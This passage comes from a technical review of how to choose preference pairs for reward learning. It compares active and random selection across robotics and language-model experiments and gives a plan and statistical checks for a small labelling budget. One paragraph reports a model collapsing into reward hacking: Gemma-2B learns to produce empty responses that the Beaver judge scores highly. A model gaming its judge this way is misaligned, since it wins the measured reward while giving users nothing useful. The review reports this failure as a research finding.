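The coverage rule measured distance poorly. It joined the raw states of both segments in a pair into one list of numbers and calculated the straight-line distance between lists, so it could waste labels on pairs that showed the agent lying on the floor in different positions.

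The distance also changes when the two segments swap places. In a pool of randomly ordered pairs, about half the near-copies of any pair will be in the opposite order, and the rule treats those as very different comparisons. Lee and colleagues expected the order to matter little because the program is very unlikely to draw the same two segments in both orders, but that reason doesn't cover near-copies.

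In PEBBLE, too, a coverage rule could add little. Before any labelling, PEBBLE trains the robot to visit as many different states as possible, so the pool starts out varied. It then ranks only a random sample of candidate pairs, which further limits near-duplicates.

The experiment's budget of 1,000 labels over ten sessions further reduces the value of coverage. If a kind of pair makes up 2 per cent of the pool, the first session's 100 random labels have only a 13 per cent chance of missing it, and 1,000 are practically certain to include it. A project with 100 labels would use its whole budget in the equivalent of this experiment's first session.

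B-Pref is good evidence that choosing pairs to cover the raw state space works poorly with a budget of 1,000 scripted labels. It is weaker evidence about how coverage performs in the first hundred labels or with a better measure of distance. DUO, which clusters pairs by their sequences of predicted reward differences, later beat PEBBLE on the same kind of robot, but it also changed which trajectories entered the pool.

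### Sixty labels on twelve control tasks

Zhou and Biyik tested a budget closer to that of a small project. They used 12 sets of recorded trajectories from the public D4RL collection, including walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen and a ball moving through a maze. Each run began with 8 labels and added 60 more, one at a time, from a pool of 150,000 pairs of 50-step segments. A script gave the labels and got roughly 5 to 15 per cent of them wrong.

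The experimenters compared active and random selection for five ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty, with 12 runs per task. Active selection always chose the pair with the highest mutual information. After each label, they measured the probability the reward model gave to the correct answers on 3,000 test pairs. The table shows the difference between active and random selection on this measure, averaged over the whole labelling run and on a logarithmic scale. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if active selection had no benefit.

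| Estimate of uncertainty | Gain from active selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation, a bell curve fitted around one trained network | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Zhou and Biyik's own method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a probability distribution over a small subspace of the network's weights. It updates the distribution after each label with an extended Kalman filter, a technique for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. Zhou and Biyik conclude that active selection only matched random selection for PreferenceEKF. Elsewhere they write that active selection helped all five methods, but their significance tests don't support this for PreferenceEKF or dropout.

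The ensemble, the estimate most projects would use, gained by far the most from active selection, but it started from a lower level. Active PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the active ensemble, so PreferenceEKF with random selection must have been about 0.04 ahead of the active ensemble. In this experiment, a better method of learning from the labels helped more than active selection did.

Active selection added little running time. An average run with PreferenceEKF took 12.1 minutes with active selection and 9.9 minutes with random selection. Sampling the last layer's weights instead took more than nine hours with either selection method.

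Whether active selection helped depended on the score used to choose pairs as well as on the uncertainty estimate. When Zhou and Biyik replaced mutual information with disagreement or entropy, active selection did not improve either of the two best methods, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling. With disagreement, active PreferenceEKF did far worse than random selection on two tasks, a large maze and a set of pen movements recorded from a person.

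The definition of disagreement may explain some of this. Zhou and Biyik measured the variance of the labels predicted by the sampled models (which trajectory is more likely to be preferred) rather than the variance of the predicted probabilities. If five models predict 0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.51 for a pair, their labels split two to three, the maximum disagreement for five models, although the variance of the probabilities is only about 0.0001. A near-tie that teaches the model almost nothing can therefore score as high as a pair for which some models predict probabilities near 0 and others near 1.

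The gains also disappeared with human labels. Zhou and Biyik repeated the test with crowdsourced answers from *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform and collection of human feedback for reinforcement learning. No method predicted these answers well, and none, not even the ensemble, did better with active than with random selection.

Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had different preferences. If one person prefers speed and another prefers a steady gait, no single reward function fits both. Choosing pairs by mutual information is then misleading, because it measures how much an answer would reveal about one annotator's reward function, and a disagreement between two people looks like evidence about that function. Careless answers would have a similar effect, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

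Zhou and Biyik also used the learned rewards to train policies from the recorded trajectories, with five runs each. The policies performed about equally well whichever method had trained the reward model and whether the pairs were chosen actively or at random, so more accurate rewards did not produce better policies. This test can hide differences between rewards, because a policy that learns from recordings of expert behaviour may copy them. To check, Zhou and Biyik trained policies with all rewards set to zero, and these did worse on most tasks, which suggests that the learned rewards were useful.

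### Better pairs or longer clips

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, compared the choice of pairs with the choice of clip length. They trained a simulated cheetah for two scripted annotators, one who preferred fast running and one who preferred saving energy. The system learned a separate reward model for each annotator and a set of policies that balanced the two preferences differently.

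Entropy-based selection drew ten times as many candidate pairs as needed and kept the most uncertain ones. Over five runs, the resulting policies performed slightly better than those from random selection for both annotators. Adikari and colleagues considered the gain too small to justify the added complexity and used random selection in their main experiments.

Adikari and colleagues then varied segment length, with 300 labels per annotator. Policies trained with segments of 1 or 35 steps learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps. Policies trained with 50-step segments overtook them and kept improving. The researchers conclude that how much behaviour each segment shows matters much more than which segments people compare.

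This conclusion is slightly too strong. A 50-step clip contains 50 times as much behaviour as a single step and takes longer to watch, so an equal number of labels doesn't mean equal effort. Better selection also had limited room to improve results on this task, since 260 labels per annotator were enough to produce adequate policies. Still, a project could test two clip lengths before building a selection rule, and changing the clip length doesn't require an estimate of uncertainty.

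### Random selection in the online training of language models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest set of direct comparisons for language models. It uses online DPO, in which the language model keeps writing new responses during training and learns directly from labels on them, without a separate reward model. Every comparison therefore measures the quality of the resulting policy.

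In the experiments, four open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters were trained on three kinds of task, which were giving harmless replies, giving helpful replies and following general instructions. Each task had 10,000 prompts. All the labels came from automated judges, ranging from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5. The experiments covered 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three runs for each selection rule, though not every model was paired with every judge.

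The active rule has two steps. It first ranks the prompts by an estimate of the entropy of the model's responses,

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi(y_m \mid x)$$

where $y_1$ to $y_M$ are responses that the model $\pi$ has written to prompt $x$. The score is high when the model could have answered in many ways. Log probabilities add up over the words of a response, so without a correction for length the score also favours prompts that draw long responses.

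The rule then selects the pairs with the largest DPO margin from the highest-entropy prompts. These are the pairs on which the model already has the strongest preference, so the rule selects uncertain prompts but confident comparisons, although Oh and colleagues call it uncertainty-based. Yang and colleagues had found that choosing the pairs with the largest margins worked worse than random selection, and choosing those with the smallest worked better.

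The table gives six of the 27 combinations. The win rate is the share of prompts for which the judge picks the trained model's response over the starting model's. The accuracy columns show the average change, in percentage points, on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which the training was not meant to affect.

| Task and model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
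|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 0.547 | 0.490 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 0.851 | 0.664 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 0.609 | 0.615 | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | Beaver | 0.549 | 0.759 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | DeBERTa | 0.789 | 0.974 | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 0.807 | 0.439 | +1.11 | −9.42 |

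Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations and active selection in 10. With judges from the GPT-5 family, random selection won all six comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with active selection was hardly better than its starting point according to any of the three GPT-5 judges, with win rates between 0.49 and 0.52.

This may be because a label that confirms a strong preference changes the model very little. If the model's strong preferences are usually right, a rule that selects pairs with large margins produces mostly small updates, and the model stays close to where it began.

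In six combinations, active selection beat random selection by 0.03 to 0.23 in win rate, and in all six the models trained with random selection had lost more than 9 points of accuracy on average. In its other four wins, the advantage was 0.02 or less.

These losses come from collapse, in which a model learns to exploit a flaw in the judge and stops giving useful answers. In one example with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 0.70. Beaver is a reward model for safety, and it evidently scored empty responses higher than the starting model's replies.

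Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make training more stable when the model is fragile. Small updates would have this effect, but the evidence for the claim is weak. With Llama-3.2-3B and DeBERTa on general instructions, active selection collapsed but random selection did not. In two other combinations, both methods lost more than 9 points.

Each combination also had only three runs per rule. Gemma-2B's average loss of 9.55 points has a standard deviation of 15.90, which is about what one run with a loss of 28 points and two normal runs would give. If the other large losses have the same cause, about six of the 81 runs with random selection collapsed, compared with three of the 81 with active selection, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

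Active selection also took about 20 times as long. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. This adds a lot of time when a program labels the pairs almost instantly, but three more minutes of computing would hardly matter if people had to read and compare 64 pairs of long answers in each cycle.

Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the quality of the pool. All the responses come from the current model, so even a random pair shows behaviour that the model produces. This agrees with Hu and colleagues, who drew pairs at random from recent trajectories and got better results than PEBBLE did when it selected pairs by disagreement.

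The title's claim is broader than the test, because Oh and colleagues tried only one active selection rule. They acknowledge that they did not test one that selects for diversity. A method such as BAL-PM, which spreads the labels over different prompts, could have done better or worse.

Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result for DPO in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*. Their selection rule is based on the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare an asset's average return with its risk. The rule calculates how much each of the two possible labels for a pair would change the language model, and favours pairs where the change is large compared with how much it depends on the label. With limited human preference data, the method's win rate against the responses people had preferred was up to 5 per cent higher than the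 baseline's.

A short calculation suggests how this rule differs from the one Oh and colleagues tested. If the model gives the first response a probability $p$ of being preferred, the sizes of the two possible DPO updates are in the ratio $1-p$ to $p$. They are equal when $p$ is 0.5, so a score that penalises dependence on the answer favours small margins. The two studies therefore agree in direction with Yang and colleagues' experiment, although 5 per cent is the best case, not the average.

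### Conditions that sort the results

The table lists these experiments alongside two earlier ones that also compared active with random selection. For Oh and colleagues, the number of training steps and the batch size determine the number of labels.

| Study | Labels | Batch | Labels from | Measured | Active compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Biyik | 68 | 1 | Script | Reward model | Better with three of five uncertainty estimates |
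| Zhou and Biyik | 68 | 1 | People | Reward model | No better |
| Gleave and Irving | 1,024 and 4,096 | 16 | People | Reward model | No better |
| Melo and colleagues | Thousands | 320 | People | Reward model | Better only with varied prompts on Reddit posts |
| Lee and colleagues | 1,000 and 2,000 | 100 and 200 | Script | Policy | Better with uncertainty, no better with coverage |
| Oh and colleagues | About 10,000 | 64 | Programs | Policy | No consistent gain |

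Whether active selection beats random selection seems to depend more on how many labels random selection needs to perform well than on the number of labels used. Active selection had both gains and failures with few labels and with many. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, it saved hundreds of queries on Mountain Car but could save few on Acrobot, which random selection learned quickly. The easiest way to tell whether random selection needs more labels is to train on randomly chosen pairs and see whether the results are still improving when the budget runs out.

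Luck matters more on a small budget. With 50 labels, one more or one fewer informative pair can noticeably change the reward model, and so can the random starting weights. Zhou and Biyik could detect average gains as small as 0.03 because they had 12 runs on each of 12 tasks. A project that trains only one reward model with each selection rule could easily get a better result from the worse rule.

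Batch size explains only some of the failures. Zhou and Biyik chose one pair at a time, so redundancy within a batch can't explain why dropout failed. Such redundancy is a likely reason that single scores failed in Melo and colleagues' batches of 320. Yet Lee and colleagues succeeded with batches of 200, protected only by a varied pool and a random set of candidates. Large batches do harm mainly when the pool is repetitive, and then even a batch of ten can be redundant, as in Bıyık and colleagues' robotics tests.

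The quality of the uncertainty estimate has a clearer effect. Zhou and Biyik's results on the same pools and with the same formula ranged from a gain of 0.12 with an ensemble to a small loss with dropout. Gleave and Irving found only a weak link between their ensemble's disagreement and its errors, and their active rules gained nothing. Shen and colleagues instead used distances between pretrained embeddings together with predicted probabilities, which led to better ranking of replies than the other rules they tried.

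A good uncertainty estimate doesn't guarantee that active selection will help, though. In a check on one walking task, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods, but it gained almost nothing from active selection. Calibration measures how closely a model's stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, while selection depends on which answers would improve the model. PreferenceEKF also learned quickly from random pairs, which left less room for a selection rule to improve the results.

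The advantage of active selection over random selection depends partly on the pool. If most pairs are uninformative, as on Mountain Car, a rule that avoids them has a large advantage. A rule that spreads its choices also has a large advantage if many pairs repeat the same prompt. But if the pool already consists of varied and relevant behaviour, a random pair is likely to be useful, so building a better pool tends to reduce the benefit of active selection. Oh and colleagues suspect that the pools in their language model experiments were already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to be useful.

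Active selection did less well with human labels. Ranking pairs by uncertainty alone gave no gain over random selection in Zhou and Biyik's test with crowdsourced labels, in Gleave and Irving's test, or in Melo and colleagues' test on Reddit posts, though it did help in Melo and colleagues' test on news summaries. Rules that also considered how pairs differ did better with human labels in experiments by Melo and colleagues and by Zhao and Jun.

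All these tests reused answers people had recorded earlier, so they don't show how selection affects the work of answering. In a live session, a rule that favours near-ties would slow people down. The 40-label controller study avoided this problem by using a script as the judge. For a project that pays by the hour, it is more useful to compare the rewards or policies each rule produces after the same hours of labelling, because comparing them after the same number of labels can miss the difference.

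## Planning and checking a labelling run of a few hundred comparisons

A project with 200 labels usually can't find out in advance whether active selection will beat random selection on its task, so a sensible plan uses both and checks that the selected pairs are varied. No published experiment seems to have tested the whole plan below, but experiments support several of its steps.

### A plan for 200 labels

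| Step | Labels | Which pairs | What rests on evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the pool | None | Remove overlapping segments and pairs with nearly identical members | Near-copies waste labels | How similar two pairs must be to count as copies |
| Set aside a test set | 40 | Random | Random pairs give an unbiased estimate of accuracy | Spending a fifth of the budget on testing |
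| First round, without a model | 40 | 20 that compare different clusters, 20 random | Coverage helps early in image classification | Applying this to preferences, and the even split |
| Twelve later rounds, retraining before each | 120, ten at a time | 8 by uncertainty and diversity, 2 random | Rules that combined the two did well in several preference experiments | The batch size and the random share |
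| Stop | None | None | Stable predictions are a good sign in classification | The threshold |

Near-copies have to be removed before the random draws, because a behaviour with many of them would otherwise fill the test set too. The test pairs should also come from trajectories that supply no training pairs. If neighbouring segments of the same trajectory appear in both sets, the reward model can do well on the test without learning anything general.

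There is no reward model in the first round, so distance has to be measured another way, such as with known features or a pretrained embedding. *Diversity-Based Active Learning* (2026) reports that greedy k-centre selection usually works better with distances between a model's predicted probabilities than with distances between raw features. But on one dataset, the model was barely better than guessing when labels were very scarce, so its predictions gave poor distances.

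A demonstration can replace some of these early labels. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021), simulated users gave a robot one demonstration and then answered ten questions. Without the demonstration, the robot needed 20 to 35 questions to learn the reward equally well. Three demonstrations worked less well than one on a robot-arm task, where good demonstrations were hard to give.

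In the later rounds, the program scores pairs by mutual information and picks eight that differ from each other and from the labelled pairs. A batch of ten wastes fewer labels than a larger batch if the pairs turn out to be near-copies, and Shen and colleagues' best rules worked better with smaller batches. Zhao and Jun used batches of 50 to allow for labelling delays, but 120 labels would cover only two full rounds of that size. Batches of 20 are a reasonable compromise if retraining takes longer than labelling ten pairs.

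The two random pairs in each batch protect against bad uncertainty estimates. This matters most with several annotators, since Zhou and Biyik found no advantage from active selection with crowdsourced labels. The random pairs also provide a baseline for the checks described below. By the end of the run, 44 of the 160 training labels are on random pairs.

### Changing the plan with the budget

Two hundred labels may be plenty for one task and very few for another. Hacohen and Weinshall (2023), in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited*, extend the theory that divides data into an easy region and a hard one. If a share $q$ of $B$ labels goes to the easy region, the total error is

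$$p\,E(qB) + (1-p)\,E(\alpha(1-q)B)$$

where $p$ is the easy region's share of the data, $E$ is the error after a given number of labels and $\alpha$ is how efficiently the hard region uses labels. In their example, $E(x)=e^{-0.1x}$, $p=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.05$. The best share for the easy region is then almost 100 per cent with 30 labels, 50 per cent with 63 and 19 per cent with 200. At 63 labels, random selection already gives the best split, so active selection can't improve on it.

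Nobody knows these quantities for a real task, so Hacohen and Weinshall propose a test called SelectAL, which uses only existing labels:

1. Make three copies of the labelled set.
2. Remove about 5 per cent of the examples from each copy. Remove the most typical examples from one, the most unusual from another and random examples from the third.
3. Train a model on each copy and compare their accuracy by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some labels for testing.
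4. Find the copy with the lowest accuracy and select more examples of the kind missing from it.

The rules that remove examples must not use the labels. When Hacohen and Weinshall used BADGE, a rule that relies on a trained network, removing the examples it chose did less harm than removing random ones at every budget. They suggest that examples no longer appear valuable once a network has trained on them.

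On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a rule designed for low budgets gave 35.1 per cent accuracy with 200 labels, compared with 31.8 for random selection and 30.2 for entropy. With 30,000 labels, BADGE gave 88.1 per cent, compared with 87.2 for random selection and 87.1 for the low-budget rule. SelectAL chose the better kind of rule at both budgets. With 8,000 labels, most rules did about as well as random selection.

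The test is less practical for preferences, because five per cent of 160 training labels is eight, and removing eight would probably have too small an effect to measure. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland also report in *Uncertainty Herding* that their attempts to replicate SelectAL gave very inconsistent results, although they did not have the original code.

Their own method shifts gradually from coverage to uncertainty instead of choosing between them. It adds examples one at a time to a set $S$, which starts with the labelled examples, so as to maximise

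$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} U(x_n)\,\max_{x' \in S} k(x_n,x')$$

Here $U$ is the model's uncertainty about an example and $k$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. An example is worth selecting if many uncertain examples resemble it and no example already in $S$ does.

Suppose a pool has three groups of pairs, where the pairs in each group are nearly identical to each other but unlike those in the other groups. The table shows what selecting one pair from each group would add, before dividing by $N$.

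| Group | Pairs | Uncertainty of each | Coverage only | Both | Uncertainty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 0.1 |
| B | 20 | 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 |
| C | 5 | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |

Coverage selects the large group A, uncertainty selects the small group C, and the combined score selects group B. Two settings move the method from coverage towards uncertainty as labels accumulate. One is a temperature, which divides the model's outputs before they become probabilities. The program sets it by checking the model's calibration on held-out labels. A poor early model gets a high temperature, which makes the model almost equally uncertain about every example. The other is the distance within which examples count as similar. It equals the smallest distance between any two labelled examples, so it shrinks as the labelled set grows.

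On CIFAR-100, the method was on average 5.5 points more accurate than random selection at low budgets and 2.1 points more accurate at high ones. Uncertainty alone was 0.3 points worse than random selection at low budgets and 1.1 points better at high ones. Coverage alone was 4.1 points better at low budgets and 2.2 points worse at high ones. Greedy k-centre selection was worse than random selection at every budget on all five image collections, so it is a risky choice for the first round.

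Both settings can cause problems with preference pairs. If two labelled pairs are nearly identical, the similarity distance falls almost to zero and the method selects by uncertainty alone. A high temperature evens out entropy scores, but it shrinks every pair's mutual information by roughly the same factor, so their relative differences barely change. A simple but untested substitute for the temperature is to raise the mutual information to a power that increases from 0 to 1 over the run.

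The number of labels in each step should also change with the budget. With 50 labels, a 40-label test set would leave only 10 for training, so a project might instead use 30 labels for the first round, select the rest in batches of five and rely on cross-validation. With 1,000 labels, it could use 200 for testing, 100 for the first round and the rest in 14 batches of 50. These numbers are also based on judgement.

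### When the goal is to rank a fixed set

Some projects only need to rank a fixed set of trajectories, such as one from each of several controllers. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated this problem with 100 items, each with a hidden value. A script compared the items and gave more ties and wrong answers when their values were close. The researchers measured how well each method's estimated values correlated with the hidden ones.

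Swiss InfoGain borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, where players face opponents with similar scores. All items start with the same rating, so the first pairs are random. After each round, the program updates the ratings and favours pairs with a high $p(1-p)$, whose ratings are close. Borda–Copeland compares every pair of items, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 items, and scores each item by its number of wins.

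Swiss InfoGain gave the most accurate values over most of the range from 500 to 20,000 comparisons. It usually ran out of informative pairs before 2,500 comparisons. Borda–Copeland clearly overtook it only after more than 15,000 comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs did so only after more than 17,500.

A budget of 200 labels is below the range tested in the simulation. Small budgets usually work because a reward model applies what it learns about one item to similar ones, and the simulation had no reward model. The Bradley–Terry model may have done badly partly because its fitting procedure took only 20 small steps. Comparing 20 trajectories with each other takes 190 labels, so a project that only needs to rank 20 could label every pair.

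### Signs that the selected pairs are too similar

Distance to the nearest selected pair is the most direct check. If $\psi_i$ is the feature difference of pair $i$, the program calculates

$$d_i = \min_{j \neq i}\,\min\big(\lVert\psi_i-\psi_j\rVert,\ \lVert\psi_i+\psi_j\rVert\big)$$

over all the other pairs in the batch and those already labelled. The second distance allows for pairs whose members appear in the opposite order. In the earlier example of seven hopping pairs, the median $d_i$ is 0.14 for the three speed pairs and 2.5 for a batch of speed 1, height 1 and the hop-and-fall pair. Distances shrink as labels accumulate, so the fair comparison is with random pairs drawn in the same round. A median below half of theirs is a reasonable warning level.

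It also helps to divide the pool into clusters before labelling and count how many each batch reaches. With $k$ clusters of equal size, $n$ random pairs reach on average

$$k\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{n}\right)$$

of them. Ten random pairs should reach about eight of 20 clusters, so a batch that reaches only two or three is suspicious. A rule that picks one pair per cluster will always pass if the check uses the same clusters, so the check should use a different representation of the pairs.

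The smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix can reveal a gap that clusters miss. As in the earlier two-feature example, the matrix is the prior precision plus the sum of $p(1-p)\,vv^\top$ over the labelled pairs, where $v$ is a pair's feature difference. Its smallest eigenvalue measures how much the labels and the prior together constrain the least-tested combination of features. With an identity prior and even odds, 20 labels on the speed pair $(2,0)$ give eigenvalues of 21 and 1, so the labels add nothing about height. Ten labels on that pair and ten on the height pair $(0,1.5)$ give 11 and 6.6. The eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue is the combination of features that the next labels should test.

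This check also needs features with comparable scales, and a language model's embedding needs to be reduced to fewer dimensions first. With 4,096 dimensions and 200 labels, at least 3,896 eigenvalues stay at their prior values, however varied the pairs are. Keeping only the ten directions in which the pool varies most makes the check meaningful, though it may leave out a direction that people care about.

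A high share of ties and skips among the selected pairs may mean that the two members of each pair are too alike. The two random pairs in each batch give a baseline for that share. After six batches, 20 ties or skips among 48 selected pairs and two among 12 random ones would be a reason to watch some of the clips. It would not prove there was a problem, because uncertainty rules produced more ties in Lee and colleagues' tests and still led to better policies.

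Finally, before training on a new batch of labels, the program can record how many of them the old model predicted correctly. If the old model gives the two members of each selected pair even odds, it should get about five of ten right. When the answers are independent, the chance of getting at least nine right or at least nine wrong is about 2 per cent. Ten near-copies will tend to be all right or all wrong together, so either extreme is a warning that the batch may contain near-copies. A long run of correct predictions can also mean that the model is less confident than it should be, in which case the rule is spending the labelling budget on answers the model already predicts.

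### What a small test set can show

If a reward model predicts a share $a$ of $n$ random test labels correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 75 per cent accuracy, the standard error is 6.8 percentage points with 40 test labels and 3.1 with 200. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 62 to 88 per cent with 40 labels and 69 to 81 per cent with 200. Leaving out ties widens the interval. If eight of the 40 answers are ties, the standard error rises to 7.7 points.

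Forty test labels can be enough to show that a reward model has learned something, but they are usually too few to show that one selection rule beat another. If each model is tested on a separate set of 40, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 9.7 points, so one rule would need to be about 19 points better for the difference to be clear.

Testing both models on the same pairs helps, because only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose there are eight such pairs among 40, and the new rule's model is right on six of them. It is then 10 percentage points more accurate, but two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven 29 per cent of the time. With 200 test pairs and the same proportions, the new rule's model would be right on 30 of 40 such pairs, and the chance would fall to about 0.2 per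 cent.

Most small projects cannot collect enough test labels to detect smaller differences. When exactly one of the two models is right on 20 per cent of pairs, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference requires about 620 test labels if both models are tested on the same pairs. With separate test sets, it requires about 1,090 labels for each model.

Actively selected pairs don't represent the pool, so reusing them as a test set to save labels can give a misleading accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 80 per cent of easy pairs, which make up four-fifths of the pool, and on 55 per cent of hard ones. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 75 per cent, but if nine-tenths of the selected pairs are hard, its accuracy on those is only 57.5 per cent. Comparing two selection rules this way would be even worse, because the model trained with the rule that finds harder pairs would also be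 tested on harder pairs. Importance weights can correct the average if every pair had a known chance of selection, but unequal weights reduce the effective sample size.

The pairs left in the pool are biased the opposite way, because the selection rule has removed many of the hard ones. *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2022) describes the remaining pool as "shrinking and systematically biased". Removing 160 pairs hardly changes a pool of 100,000, but 160 is more than half of the 280 pairs in the controller study.

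Repeated simulated runs can show how a rule would do with different starting labels, which even a very large test set can't, and they need no human labels. A script with a known reward labels the same pool many times, and in each run both rules get the same starting labels and the same test pairs. If the difference between the rules has a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, 30 runs reduce the standard error of the average difference to 0.9 points. The script should make mistakes and give ties, as people do. It is best to try several plausible rewards, because a rule may do well only when the reward has the form the model assumes.

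### When to stop

Most small projects stop labelling when the budget runs out. But stopping early leaves labels for testing, and a project with flexible funding needs a way to tell when another batch is no longer worthwhile. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) divides a stopping rule into what to measure, which data to measure it on, and the condition for stopping. The rule also depends on the goal, and *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) distinguishes stopping at a required level of performance from stopping when performance can no longer improve.

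Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, compared 13 rules for when to stop labelling on nine classification datasets, adding ten labels at a time. They looked for rules that need no extra labels for validation, because they argue that collecting those labels defeats the purpose of active learning. One of the best rules measured how well the predictions of successive models agreed on a fixed set of unlabelled examples. With support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, this agreement had a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy, compared with 0.53 for accuracy on newly selected labels. However, a stopping rule based on the latter measure worked better with neural networks.

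The agreement rule is easy to adapt. After each round, the program predicts the answers for the same 1,000 random pairs, which it never selects for labelling, and compares them with the previous model's predictions. The usual threshold is a kappa of 0.99, where kappa measures agreement corrected for chance. If each answer is equally likely, this allows the two models to disagree on only five pairs. Two neural networks trained on the same labels from different starting weights may disagree more than that, so a better threshold is the disagreement between two such networks.

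Predictions can also stop changing because the last few batches were alike and the model learned nothing from them. A project should therefore stop early only if the batches also pass the similarity checks. The 40 test labels are worth collecting even though the stopping rule doesn't use them, because a model's predictions can be stable and still wrong.

*Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) proposes a more direct approach, which compares the expected gain from more labels with their price. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues write the total cost as

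$$(1-a)mn + jl$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy, $m$ the cost of a mistake, $n$ the number of predictions over the model's lifetime, $j$ the number of labels and $l$ the cost of one label. In one of their examples, a model reads 336,000 mammograms, a mistake costs \$10,742 and a label costs \$13.60. Improving accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point would save about \$3.6 million, enough to pay for some 265,000 labels. In another, an advertiser makes 2,000 predictions, with mistakes costing \$20 and labels \$1. An improvement of a whole point would pay for only 400 labels.

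A reward model's mistakes are harder to price, because misranking two nearly equal hops does almost no harm, while rewarding a dangerous movement may do a lot. The penalty-based stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues, described earlier, doesn't require a price for mistakes. In simulations on four tasks, the rule came close to the best possible total of information minus penalties. But they first had to tune the size of the penalty on 100 simulated users, and the rule relies on the model's own estimate of how much it has left to learn.

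### Time costs beyond the labels

The 13 retrainings in the plan can take longer than the labelling. At four seconds each, 200 comparisons of short clips take about 13 minutes. If retraining takes three minutes, an annotator who waits before each of the 12 later batches waits 36 minutes. Batches of 20 would halve the waiting time. When each comparison takes five minutes of reading, as in Gleave and Irving's estimate for summaries, the labelling takes almost 17 hours and the waits add little to the total.

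In a study by Bıyık and colleagues with 15 people, the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait. *APReL* recommends generating questions in batches to reduce waiting, although this usually increases the number of questions needed. Annotators can also label the test pairs and the random pairs while the model retrains, since neither set depends on the model. Spreading the test pairs over the session also lets them reflect any change in how the annotator judges.

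Harder questions also take annotators longer to answer, which is easy to miss when counting only labels. If a random pair takes four seconds to judge and a selected pair takes six, active selection has to reduce the number of labels by a third just to match random selection on annotators' time. The time per answer is easy to record for the selected and random pairs in each batch. If the selected pairs take much longer and the simulated runs show no clear reduction in the number of labels needed, the pairs in the remaining batches should be chosen at random.
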